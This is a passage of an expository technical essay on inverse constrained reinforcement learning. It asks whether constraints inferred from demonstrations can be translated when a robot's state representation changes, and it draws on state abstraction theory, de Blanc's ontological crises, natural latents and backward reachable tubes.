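# Do Inferred Constraints Survive a Change of State Representation?

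## What is an inferred constraint, and what counts as a change of representation?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a branch of machine learning that estimates unwritten rules from the behaviour of people or machines that already follow them. For example, drivers merging onto a motorway accept a smaller gap between cars in slow, dense traffic and want a larger one in bad weather, but few could write this rule as a formula. An ICRL algorithm takes recordings of such behaviour and a statement of the drivers' goal, and computes which situations they must have been avoiding. The output is an *inferred constraint*, which engineers can impose on a robot or self-driving car learning its own task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the motorway example and also discusses uses in robot control, healthcare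 and sports analytics.

An inferred constraint is a rule about measurements. If the recordings give each car's speed and its distance from the next car, the constraint is a rule about speeds and distances, and a vehicle that measures neither cannot apply it directly. Measurements often change, as when robots get new cameras and arms, or software teams merge or split the categories on a map. A constraint inferred under one description of the world may or may not forbid the right things under another, depending on what the algorithm stored and what has changed.

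### The constrained decision problem

Researchers usually model the setting as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent (the program or robot making the choices) acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the *dynamics* p(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state s′. A *reward* function r(s, a) scores the step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

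*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the default description of states is an unstructured list, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. A more useful description treats each state as a vector of *features*, which are measured or computed variables such as the distance to the nearest person. A learner's *state representation* is the set of variables it receives to describe a situation.

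Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Many tasks also carry limits that no amount of reward should override, and a constrained MDP expresses them with a cost function c(s, a) and a budget α. The problem is then to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ α,

where E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. If costs are never negative and α is zero, the agent may never enter a state-action pair that has a cost, and the constraint is *hard*. A positive α makes it *soft*. Soft constraints are looser than they may sound: Liu and colleagues point out that they permit a pair whose cost far exceeds the budget, so long as the agent seldom gets there. Much of the work on constraint inference assumes hard constraints.

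*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) uses a car as its standard example. A generic model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². The speed limit on a particular road adds a state constraint by ruling out every state above 100 km/h. A particular engine adds an action constraint by ruling out every acceleration above 4 m/s². A feature constraint rules out every state-action pair in which a chosen feature is present.

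### Inferring a constraint from behaviour

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) explain the inference with a cartoon in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches a goal, and two bridges lead there. The lower bridge is the shorter route, but in the real world a lion occupies it. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. The agent trains in a simulator that has no lion.

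The algorithm first computes the best policy for the stated reward with no constraint, and this policy crosses the lower bridge. It then compares the policy with the recordings, in which the expert passed up available reward. Since the method assumes that the expert wanted the reward, only a prohibition can explain the difference. The algorithm therefore marks the lower bridge as forbidden and computes the best policy again. On a larger map, the new policy may take another short cut that the expert never used, and the algorithm forbids that one too. It stops when the computed policy reproduces the expert's behaviour.

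By the end, the algorithm has stored the constraint as a rule about the coordinates of a bridge, with no variable for lions. If a new map numbered its squares differently, the lion would still be at the bridge, but the stored rule would apply to a different place.

ICRL grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. IRL is ambiguous because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. ICRL removes part of the ambiguity by assuming the task reward is known. That is a strong assumption, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) names it as one of two restrictions on existing methods; the other is that all the recordings come from a single type of expert. Even with a known reward, several different forbidden regions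 can fit the same recordings equally well, and the usual remedy is to prefer the smallest.

### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Scobee and Sastry turned this reasoning into a calculation of probabilities. They assume an expert who is good at the task but not perfect, using a model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues had introduced for IRL in 2008. The probability of a trajectory ξ grows exponentially with its total reward R(ξ):

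P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z.

This holds for every trajectory that the dynamics and the constraints allow, and all others have probability zero. The parameter β describes how closely the expert pursues the reward. When β is zero, the actions are random, and as β grows, they approach the optimum. The partition function Z, which is the sum of exp(β R(ξ)) over all allowed trajectories, makes the probabilities add up to one.

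Adding a constraint C removes trajectories, so Z shrinks to Z(C). For N independent demonstrations, none of which breaks C, the likelihood is

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(β R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(β R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ.

The numerator does not depend on C, so the likelihood is highest when Z(C) is as small as possible without C ruling out anything the expert did. The best constraint therefore forbids the routes that an unconstrained agent would most probably have taken but the expert never took.

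We can illustrate the strength of the effect with invented numbers. Suppose the lower route earns −4 and the upper route −6, there are no other routes, and β is 1. An unconstrained expert would choose the upper bridge with probability exp(−6) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)), or about 12 per cent, so the probability of ten upper crossings in a row would be less than one in a billion. If the constraint forbids the lower bridge, that probability is one.

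Taken literally, the criterion is best satisfied by forbidding every state-action pair that does not occur in the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry avoid this absurd result by considering only *minimal* constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature, and by adding them one at a time. In each round, the algorithm calculates what share of the currently expected trajectories would violate each candidate constraint. It discards any candidate that a demonstration violates, then adds the remaining candidate that rules out the largest share of trajectories. It stops once another constraint would hardly improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour. This greedy procedure may not find the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry proved that it always rules out at least about 63 per cent of the trajectory probability that the best combination of the same size would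 rule out.

In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the constraints the method selected agreed with the true ones, but it missed some. One it missed was a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that leads away from the goal and that hardly any agent would make anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very permissive stopping rule, the predicted behaviour fitted the demonstrations closely even though many of the selected constraints were false, so a good fit is weak evidence that a constraint is correct.

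In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm divided the floor into cells one foot square and took its reward function from earlier walks through the empty space. It correctly placed an obstacle in the centre, but marked only some of the cells that the obstacle covered and three that it did not. The output is again a list of cells defined by one grid, so it does not identify cells in a finer or shifted grid.

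The method's likelihood holds exactly only for deterministic dynamics, where each action has a single outcome. The algorithm also cannot learn a constraint if even one demonstration breaks it.

### Neural constraints

Forbidden states can't be listed when positions and speeds vary continuously, so Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network ζ(s, a). Its output lies between 0 and 1, close to 1 for a permitted state-action pair and close to 0 for a forbidden one. The product of these outputs along a trajectory replaces the yes-or-no test of whether the trajectory is allowed. Training adjusts the network using the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is the average of ∇ log ζ(ξ) over the expert's trajectories minus its average over trajectories from the current constrained policy. This raises ζ where the expert goes and lowers it where only the learner goes. A further term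 rewards outputs near 1 to keep the forbidden region small. Between updates to the network, the policy trains under a soft constraint with a tiny budget, because the network never outputs exactly 1 and a budget of zero would rule out every policy.

In simulation, the method reached expert-level performance with two walking robots, one with 18 state variables and one with 113, that had to stay out of the region x < −3. The true constraint thus involved one coordinate, but the likelihood does not distinguish that coordinate from other variables that happened to vary with it in the recordings.

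Later methods differ mainly in the data they require. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a variant in which the constraint is a classifier trained to separate the states the learner visits from those the expert visits. The learner must therefore visit states the expert avoided, some of which are dangerous. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this danger by fitting a local model of the dynamics to safe demonstrations and using it to generate nearby trajectories with a higher reward. The expert would presumably have taken those trajectories if they had been allowed, so the method treats them as likely violations.

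All of these constraints are functions of the states and actions in the setting where the recordings were made. None of the methods includes a procedure for handling a change in those inputs.

### Changes of representation

Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, define the pure case of a change of representation. The source and target settings have the same underlying states, actions, dynamics and reward, and only the observations (the form in which the agent receives the state) differ. In one of their examples, a robot that navigates a corridor gets a camera that records depth as well as colour, while the corridor and the robot's wheels stay the same. Under this definition, the old and new observations can be related in several ways.

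*Recoding* renames states one to one. For example, a delivery robot's map switches from metres to feet, or, as in one of Byrd and colleagues' experiments, a simulated racing game changes its colour palette. (The colour change counts as a recoding only if no two old colours become the same new one.) All the information is still there, but a network trained on the old colours now receives inputs that mean something else. Byrd and colleagues avoided this problem with a policy that reads no images, only its own past rewards and actions. Its average score in the racing game was 775 with the old colours and 716 with the new ones, a small difference given how widely single runs varied. This approach doesn't work for an inferred constraint. The target setting still provides a reward signal but no cost signal, and the constraint is inferred because that cost signal is missing.

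*Coarsening* merges states. Suppose a warehouse robot's detector used to distinguish people from pillars, and a cheaper replacement reports "obstacle" for both. Formally, a function φ assigns each old state to a group, and the learner sees only the group. States can also merge because an agent loses access to sensitive data, such as the inventory figures mentioned by Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) in *Transfer RL across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization*.

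*Refinement* splits states, so the new description contains everything in the old one and more. Sun and colleagues give the example of a patrol robot that gets a higher-resolution camera. Many new images correspond to one old image, and reducing the resolution of any of them recovers the old image.

The two descriptions often share only some of their variables when the body or the kind of sensor changes. *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a three-link robot arm and a four-link one. Their states have different numbers of dimensions, so a list of joint angles for one arm can't describe the other, but both have an end-effector (the hand or tool at the tip) whose position means the same thing for both. Anwar and colleagues relied on such an overlap when they imposed a constraint learned from one simulated robot on another and gave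 the network only the x and y position. Replacing a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, with a camera may leave even less in common.

Real upgrades seldom involve only one of these kinds of change. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) divides the differences between single-arm robots into viewpoint, the shape of the gripper and arm, and visual appearance, and new equipment can change all three at once. Whatever the combination, many transfer methods need to know how the old variables relate to the new ones, a relation that Taylor and Stone (2009) called an inter-task mapping in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*. If no human provides this mapping, the agent has to learn it.

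### Changed dynamics and unfamiliar inputs

A change of dynamics does not change the state variables. When a warehouse floor gets wet, the robot still measures position and speed, but it takes longer to stop. The area it must not enter stays the same, but the robot has to brake earlier because the backward reachable tube (the set of states from which it can no longer avoid a violation) has grown.

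Most published work on transfer changes the dynamics and keeps the state variables the same. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists four things that can vary between training and testing (the initial states, the dynamics, the reward and the function that turns states into observations) and finds that most of the papers it tabulates vary the dynamics. Byrd and colleagues (2026) report the same for robotics. In constraint inference, the robust method that Liu and colleagues single out also handles a mismatch in the dynamics, and they add that most test beds are simulated. When a paper reports that a constraint "generalises", the variables have usually not changed, so readers should check this first.

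Inputs can be unfamiliar without a change of representation, as when a robot trained by day works at dusk with the same camera and pixel format. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) classes a change of lighting on the same robot as a domain shift, separate from the problems of a new body. A workable test for a change of representation is whether an identical situation, including the lighting, would still produce an identical reading. It would at dusk, where the robot simply hasn't met the situation before, but not after a palette swap. The two cases can be hard to tell apart from the network's inputs alone, since both produce pixels unlike any in its training data.

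These changes also occur together, and a new body nearly always brings new dynamics. Domae and colleagues observe that the same commanded displacement can have different physical effects on two robots, and that a different gripper changes both the contact with an object and the recovery from an error. They classified 21 groups of methods, and none had safe stopping and recovery as its main remaining problem. They take this as a sign that the problem has been neglected, not solved. There is therefore little evidence about safety on new bodies.

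Coarsening can even make the dynamics appear to change when the world has not. In an example from *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), states 2a and 2b lead to different successors, 3 and 4. If a representation merges 2a with 2b, predicting the successor requires knowing how the agent got there. The merged representation therefore lacks the Markov property, which the inference algorithms assume.

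### Two measures of success

A transferred constraint can fail in two ways. It can permit behaviour it should forbid, which is measured by counting violations of the true constraint in the target setting. It can also be *over-conservative*, forbidding behaviour that is safe. Neither measure is enough on its own, because a robot that never moves commits no violations and a robot with no constraint never forgoes a safe action.

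Anwar and colleagues report violations per time step and the reward the agent collects in a world where a violation ends the episode. Reward is a convenient but imperfect measure of over-conservatism, because it also falls when training goes badly and is unaffected by a needless ban on an area that the present task never requires. Violation counts also miss errors that don't affect the present task. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed a ban on diagonal moves, which led to no violations in their grid because no agent had a reason to move diagonally, but a robot with a different task might do so constantly. Scobee and Sastry's false positive rate, the share of inferred constraints that are not true constraints, is a more direct check on over-conservatism. Computing it requires already knowing the true constraint, which the designer of a simulation does but a warehouse manager usually does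 not.

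## When can a constraint be translated into a new description at all?

Let W be the set of situations that can arise. The old equipment gives each situation w in W a description f(w), and the new equipment gives it a description g(w). An old constraint forbids some of the old descriptions, and therefore forbids the set F of situations that f maps to them. Translating the constraint means finding a rule about new descriptions that forbids exactly the situations in F.

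Such a rule exists exactly when g never gives the same description to a forbidden and a permitted situation. In symbols,

g(w) = g(w′) implies that w and w′ are both in F or both outside it.

When g(w) = g(w′), any rule about new descriptions must either forbid both w and w′ or permit both. If one is in F, the set of forbidden situations, and the other is not, every such rule misclassifies one of them. If no such pair exists, the rule "forbid a description whenever some situation in F has it" forbids exactly the situations in F.

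Whether the condition holds depends on which situations can arise. A detector that confuses people with pillars loses no information in a warehouse without pillars. It also depends on how much of the record counts as the description. One reading may not distinguish a standing person from a pillar, but a minute of readings often will, because people move. A robot with a memory can therefore obey some constraints that a robot without one can't express.

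The condition applies to the old constraint whether or not it is correct. If the inference algorithm missed a ban or inferred one that doesn't exist, an exact translation reproduces the mistake.

### Merged states

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 100 close approaches in a week, 30 to people and 70 to boxes, and the old constraint forbids the 30 approaches to people. A new sensor then reports only "obstacle" in all 100 cases. Forbidding close approaches to obstacles would prevent all 30 violations but block 70 harmless moves, while permitting them would block nothing but allow all 30 violations. If the robot permits a random share p of the approaches, it averages 30p violations and 70(1 − p) blocked harmless moves, or 15 and 35 when p is one half. No rule based on this reading alone can improve on that trade-off.

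When states merge, a soft constraint can be translated by averaging its costs, but the average can be wrong at a site with a different mix of states. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* defines the reward of a merged state as a weighted average of the original rewards. Suppose the same formula is applied to a cost of 1 for each close approach to a person, and the new description labels both people and objects "obstacles". If 30 of every 100 obstacles are people at the site where the weights were set, every approach to an obstacle costs 0.3. Ignoring discounting, a budget of 3 then allows ten approaches, of which three on average will be to people. In a warehouse where 60 of every 100 obstacles are people, the same ten approaches would include six to people on average, but the robot would still record a cost of 3. Under a hard constraint, the size of the average makes no difference,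 because any cost above zero forbids the approach.

### State abstraction

Computer scientists have studied for decades which states a learner may safely merge. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the work into one scheme. Each type of abstraction has a test for pairs of states, and a function φ of that type may merge two states only if they pass. Their five tests, from the strictest to the most permissive, require that the two states have

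- the same reward for each action, and the same probability of moving into each merged group;
- the same expected total reward for each action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards;
- the same expected total reward for each action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards;
- the same best action, with the same value;
- the same best action.

Any abstraction that satisfies one test also satisfies those below it. Li and colleagues proved that an abstraction satisfying any of the first four tests preserves an optimal policy, but one that satisfies only the last sometimes does not.

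The translation condition fits the same scheme, with the test that two states are either both forbidden or both permitted. None of the five tests implies this condition, since all five concern the reward. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that must walk down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. The agent's sideways position has no effect on the reward or on its progress, so even the strictest test allows all the squares in a row to merge. A hallway 8 squares wide and 10 long shrinks from 80 states to 10 with no loss of reward. But if fragile exhibits stood along the left wall and the agent had to keep off the squares beside them, every merged row would contain one forbidden square and seven permitted ones, so the constraint could not be stated in terms of the merged states.

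Splitting each row into its forbidden and permitted parts would restore the constraint, with 20 states instead of 10. That is enough to state the constraint, but to obey it the agent must also foresee which actions lead to a violation. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives a suitable algorithm. It starts from any division of the states into blocks and splits the blocks, no more than necessary, until all the states in a block have the same probability of moving to each other block under each action. If it started from two blocks in the hallway, forbidden and permitted, it would first separate the column next to the forbidden one, from which a step left is a violation, then the next column, and so on until all eight columns were distinct. If the algorithm must also keep track of the exit row, it separates the ten rows in the same way and ends with all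 80 squares. Merging the squares in each row seemed to lose nothing only because the problem had been described without the exhibits. An agent that can stop at once could manage with fewer than 80 states.

The same gap appears when an abstraction itself is transferred. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe an algorithm that solves several source tasks, finds which features matter in each, and keeps a feature in the target task if it mattered in any of them. In their example, a state consists of two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Depending on which of three tests the algorithm applies, it keeps both coordinates and the colour, both coordinates, or only one coordinate. It drops the counter every time, since raising the counter only lowers the reward. If the target task forbade high values of the counter, no rule about the remaining features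 could express the ban. Keeping every feature that mattered in any source task is cautious, but the algorithm judges whether a feature mattered by its effect on the reward.

### New distinctions

A constraint can always be translated when the new description refines the old one, because some function h recovers the old description from the new: f(w) = h(g(w)). The translated rule applies h to the new description and then applies the old constraint to the result. A robot that used to see "obstacle" and now sees "person" or "box" can treat both as obstacles and keep its distance.

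This rule is exact but may still be a poor one, because it blocks the 70 harmless approaches to boxes even though the new sensor makes it possible to allow them. Engineers can't tell from the demonstrations whether it should block them, because recordings made in the old description look the same whether an expert who kept away from every "obstacle" was avoiding both people and boxes or had met only people. If somebody kept the raw video, engineers could run the new detector over it and find out. Otherwise they need new demonstrations or a human decision.

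The old description can also prevent an algorithm from learning the constraint. Suppose the expert walked up to boxes freely and never approached a person. The old recordings would show 70 close approaches to obstacles, so Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would discard the ban on approaching obstacles, leaving no constraint to translate. With the better sensor, the algorithm would find the ban on approaching people, but only if it ran again on recordings that distinguished people from boxes.

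### Renamed states

Recoding is the easiest case in principle, because the forbidden descriptions get new names but the set of forbidden situations stays the same. A classifier trained on the old names can still fail, either by missing forbidden situations or by flagging allowed ones.

If a classifier keeps its old threshold after a change of units, its constraint can become too strict or too lax. In Anwar and colleagues' walking robots, the forbidden region is x < −3. If x is in metres and the robot's software switches to feet, the classifier forbids everything beyond −3 feet, or about −0.91 metres, and the robot loses more than two metres of safe floor. After the same switch, a rule that forbids coming within 1 metre of a person applies only within 1 foot, or about 0.30 metres. With images and a large neural network, an engineer has no simple threshold to inspect, and the direction of the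 error is hard to predict.

The mismatch can be repaired by converting each new reading back to the old form before passing it to the classifier. For a change of units, this takes one multiplication. For a new camera, somebody has to work out how its readings correspond to the old camera's, for example by running both side by side and collecting pairs of readings. If the translation condition holds, a correct rule exists, but people may not have the information they need to find it.

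### Inferring the constraint again

Instead of translating the constraint, an engineer could convert the demonstrations to the new description and run the inference algorithm again. The result can differ from the translated constraint even when the two descriptions contain the same information, because the algorithm is biased toward few constraints, and what counts as one constraint depends on how the description divides the world into features.

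Suppose a warehouse has five aisles, A to E. Without constraints, a robot would use A and B on 40 per cent of trips each, C and D on 1 per cent each, and E on 18 per cent. In ten demonstrations the expert always uses E. The first description lists each aisle's name and whether it is narrow, and A, B and C are narrow. The candidate constraint "no narrow aisles" rules out 81 per cent of the expected trips, about twice as much as banning any one aisle could, so Scobee and Sastry's greedy method selects it first. The method then predicts E on about 95 per cent of trips. Also banning D would barely improve the match with the demonstrations, so the method stops there if its stopping rule is moderately strict.

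The second description lists each aisle's name and whether it is unlit. Aisles A, B and D are unlit. The algorithm follows the same steps and bans unlit aisles. Given a third description that lists only the names, it bans A and B separately.

| Description | Inferred constraint | Aisle C | Aisle D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and width | No narrow aisles | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Name and lighting | No unlit aisles | Permitted | Forbidden |
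| Name only | Not A, not B | Permitted | Permitted |

Every description includes the name, so each is a one-to-one recoding of the others. Any of the three constraints can therefore be translated exactly into any of the three descriptions, yet the algorithm still gives three different answers from the same ten trips. Counting forbidden states instead of constraints would favour the third answer here, but that count also depends on the description, because a finer map can divide one aisle into twenty cells.

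A similar dependence arises in planning. *Downward Path Preserving State Space Abstractions* concerns simplified versions of a planning problem in which every route corresponds to a real one. One encoding of a problem may yield such a simplification immediately, while an equivalent encoding may prevent it. Walsh and colleagues stress that their tests for merging states do not depend on the language used to describe them. Their feature-selection step does depend on that language, because it can only keep or drop the features it is given.

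Translating a constraint preserves a choice that depended partly on the first description, while inferring the constraint again means making that choice anew with different features. If the two results disagree about whether a state is allowed, the demonstrations probably never determined the answer.

### De Blanc's ontological crisis

So far the relation between the old and new descriptions has been known or obtainable. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks how an agent could work out that relation by itself. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what exists and how those things behave. An agent whose goal refers to the positions of atoms faces an *ontological crisis* if it adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are no longer basic objects, because its goal may have no clear meaning in the new theory. De Blanc discusses utility functions, which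 assign a value to each state, but a constraint is also a function on states, so the same method applies.

Designers can avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goal over its inputs, as in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent. De Blanc rejects this because an input signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the designers want. It would also help little when the agent gets a new sensor, since the inputs themselves change.

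The proposed method works on *finite state models*. Such a model has a finite set of hidden states, transition probabilities for each action, and a table of the sensor readings that each state produces. The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and gives each new state s the value U(φ(s)), where U is the old utility function. The same composition translates a constraint after a refinement, but here φ may map a new state to a probability distribution over old states. The new state's value is then the average of U over that distribution.

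To find φ, the method also fits a map ψ in the opposite direction and asks whether each model can stand in for the other. The agent should be able to take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the answer back, and get nearly what the new model predicts. The two models should also agree about sensor readings. The method therefore minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

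where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of each table. (The formula as printed has an extra factor in the two sensor terms, and the matrices don't fit together; the paper's prose describes the version given here.) The names of the states play no part, so the method should see through a pure recoding.

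De Blanc tested it on an agent that believes it stands in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A hill-climbing program, run ten times from random starting points, found several local optima, and the best gave the mapping below. The last column adds a case de Blanc does not consider, in which the old model forbade square 3.

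| New square | Corresponding old square | Value of the old goal | Cost of a ban on old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal transfers well because the ends of the corridor look different from the middle. The ban does not transfer cleanly. The middle square of the new corridor is now about half forbidden, but a hard constraint must either forbid a square or permit it. A utility function can accommodate an intermediate value more easily. If any positive cost counts as forbidden, the ban grows from one square to two. If the agent forbids only squares with a cost above one half, it permits the middle square by a margin of only thousandths. Because the corridor is symmetrical, a mirror-image solution would fit equally well and reverse the two probabilities.

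De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, so it covers an agent that revises its theory of the world but not a robot that gets a new camera or arm. De Blanc leaves changes of sensors and motors to future work, along with continuous models and time steps of different lengths.

Critics raised further doubts in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper. One thought that choosing an ontology involved so many hard philosophical problems that it was premature to look for specific algorithms. Another asked why de Blanc had picked the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric, and the paper does little to justify the choice. The formula measures the fit in both directions, which partly answers the second criticism. The objective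 measures only predictions, which is a deeper problem for constraints. It does not penalize mixing a forbidden state with a permitted one, so an error that spoils the constraint may hardly affect the score.

### Natural latents

De Blanc starts from two given models and looks for a map between them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept in one model is certain to have a counterpart in another model that nobody has seen yet. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observable variables X₁ and X₂, but may use different *latents* (unobserved variables) to explain them. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's. In the terms used above, Bob's latent corresponds to g, and the guarantee is that g never takes the same value in two situations that Alice's latent distinguishes.

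A latent satisfies *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value, and *redundancy* if X₁ and X₂ each determine its value. A latent that satisfies both is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, one portion provides no further information about a distant one.

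The main theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. For the "if" direction, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent. Alice's latent is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, so given Bob's latent it is independent of itself and must be constant. Bob's latent therefore determines it. For the "only if" direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁, and the same argument with X₂ shows that it must also be a function of X₂.

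The first half of this proof does not require Alice's model to satisfy mediation. A constraint therefore needs only redundancy to be translatable into any model of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Let X₁ be the view from a ceiling camera and X₂ the reading of a detector on the robot. If each reveals whether a person is in the aisle, every model that fully explains the connection between the two must contain that fact. If the detector reports "obstacle" for both people and boxes, the guarantee no longer holds, because Bob may use the detector's reading as his latent.

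Exact redundancy is rare because sensors are noisy. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) illustrates this with a fair coin toss and a copy of it. When the copy is perfect, the two share one bit that can be read with certainty from either. If an unrelated toss replaces the copy 1 per cent of the time, their mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but the information that can be read with certainty from either falls to zero. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates the smallest possible errors for two cameras in opposite corners of a room, assuming their readings are jointly normal. When the two feeds are nearly identical, a concept that explains all of their agreement still contains almost half a bit that one feed alone can't supply. The best compromise leaves about a fifth of a bit of agreement unexplained and about a fifth of a bit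 that one feed alone can't supply.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems allow for approximation. In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats the experiment. The two results nearly always agree, and the theorem bounds the uncertainty about which side comes up more often, given the coin's bias, at about 0.12 bits. For a rare danger, a bound of that size can be no guarantee at all. If 1 per cent of situations are forbidden, the total uncertainty about whether a given situation is forbidden is about 0.08 bits, so a model with no information about the constraint would satisfy a bound of 0.12. The rarer the danger, the smaller the error has to be, and many safety constraints concern rare events.

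Translation is harder when two models agree only approximately in their predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of roughly 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, yet the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits and the second agent's is empty. Constructing the latents in a particular way restores a bound, but a weak one. Some commenters doubted that realistic agents would differ in this way, or thought that such a large change of belief ought to change an agent's concepts. The problem could still affect a robot with a new sensor, because its old and new models will seldom make exactly the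 same predictions.

The 2025 theorem requires latents that the observations determine, not ones with some randomness of their own. Wentworth and Lorell had believed that whenever a random latent exists approximately, a determined one does too. In an update to the post that accompanied the paper, also titled *Natural Latents*, they withdrew their proof because it had a fatal flaw, so the question is open again.

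The framework does not include rewards, actions or prohibitions. It can show that the concept "person in the aisle" has a counterpart in the new model, but someone still has to find that counterpart and attach the ban to it. Agreement about passive predictions also does not determine what will happen when the robot intervenes, which is one reason to tie constraints to causal variables. Finally, the theorem applies only if the two models share some observables, so when a camera replaces a lidar, engineers must first find or learn features common to both.

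A comment in the discussion of *Natural Latents* points out that people often care about things that typical sensors come nowhere near determining, a limit that better mathematics would not remove. For example, a worker may keep out of an aisle because its goods are awaiting a safety recall, which neither the old lidar nor the new camera registers.

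## Do the algorithms recover the constraint itself?

Even a perfect translation carries over only what the inference algorithm found. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, argue that ICRL usually finds something larger than the constraint the expert had in mind. Their example is a driver who crosses a forest without hitting a tree. The driver wants to avoid the *failure set*, the states in which the car has hit a tree. The inferred constraint also forbids states in which the car is undamaged but can no longer avoid a collision. Together these states form the backward reachable tube, whose size depends on how well the car steers and brakes. A constraint learned from one car therefore depends on that car's controls and may be wrong for another vehicle.

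### Braking before a wall

Suppose a car approaches a wall head-on at speed v, and its brakes can slow it by at most a m/s². Full braking brings it to rest after v²/(2a) metres, so a crash is unavoidable when the distance d to the wall satisfies

d < v²/(2a).

At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, and one that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 m. The wall is in the same place for both cars, so they have the same failure set, but at that speed the second car's tube extends 15 m further from the wall.

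In safe recordings, the first car never travels at 10 m/s with less than 10 m to go, and the second never does so with less than 25 m to go, because they would crash. An algorithm that forbids whatever the expert never did will therefore draw the boundary in a different place for each car.

### The lemma and the theorem

Two drivers have the same car and the same goal, but one must keep out of the failure set and the other must keep out of the whole tube. Qadri and colleagues' lemma states that the two drivers have the same best policies. Any policy that enters the tube later enters the failure set, so a policy that avoids the failure set also avoids the tube. The reverse holds because the tube contains the failure set. Both drivers are therefore choosing from the same set of policies, and however many perfect demonstrations they give in this car, nobody could tell from them which rule either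 driver was following.

The proof needs more care when disturbances such as wind or a slippery floor can push the car around. Qadri and colleagues define the tube against the worst possible disturbance, so the lemma requires an expert who would stay safe even then. An expert who relied on calm weather could pass through the tube unharmed.

The lemma leaves a tie between the two sets, and the theorem shows how one kind of algorithm breaks it. The algorithm starts with no constraint and computes a policy for a learner. Both the learner and the expert maximise reward plus *entropy*, a bonus for varied actions that gives every permitted trajectory some probability. A classifier then compares the states the two policies visit. If it fits perfectly, its score for a state s is

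ĉ(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

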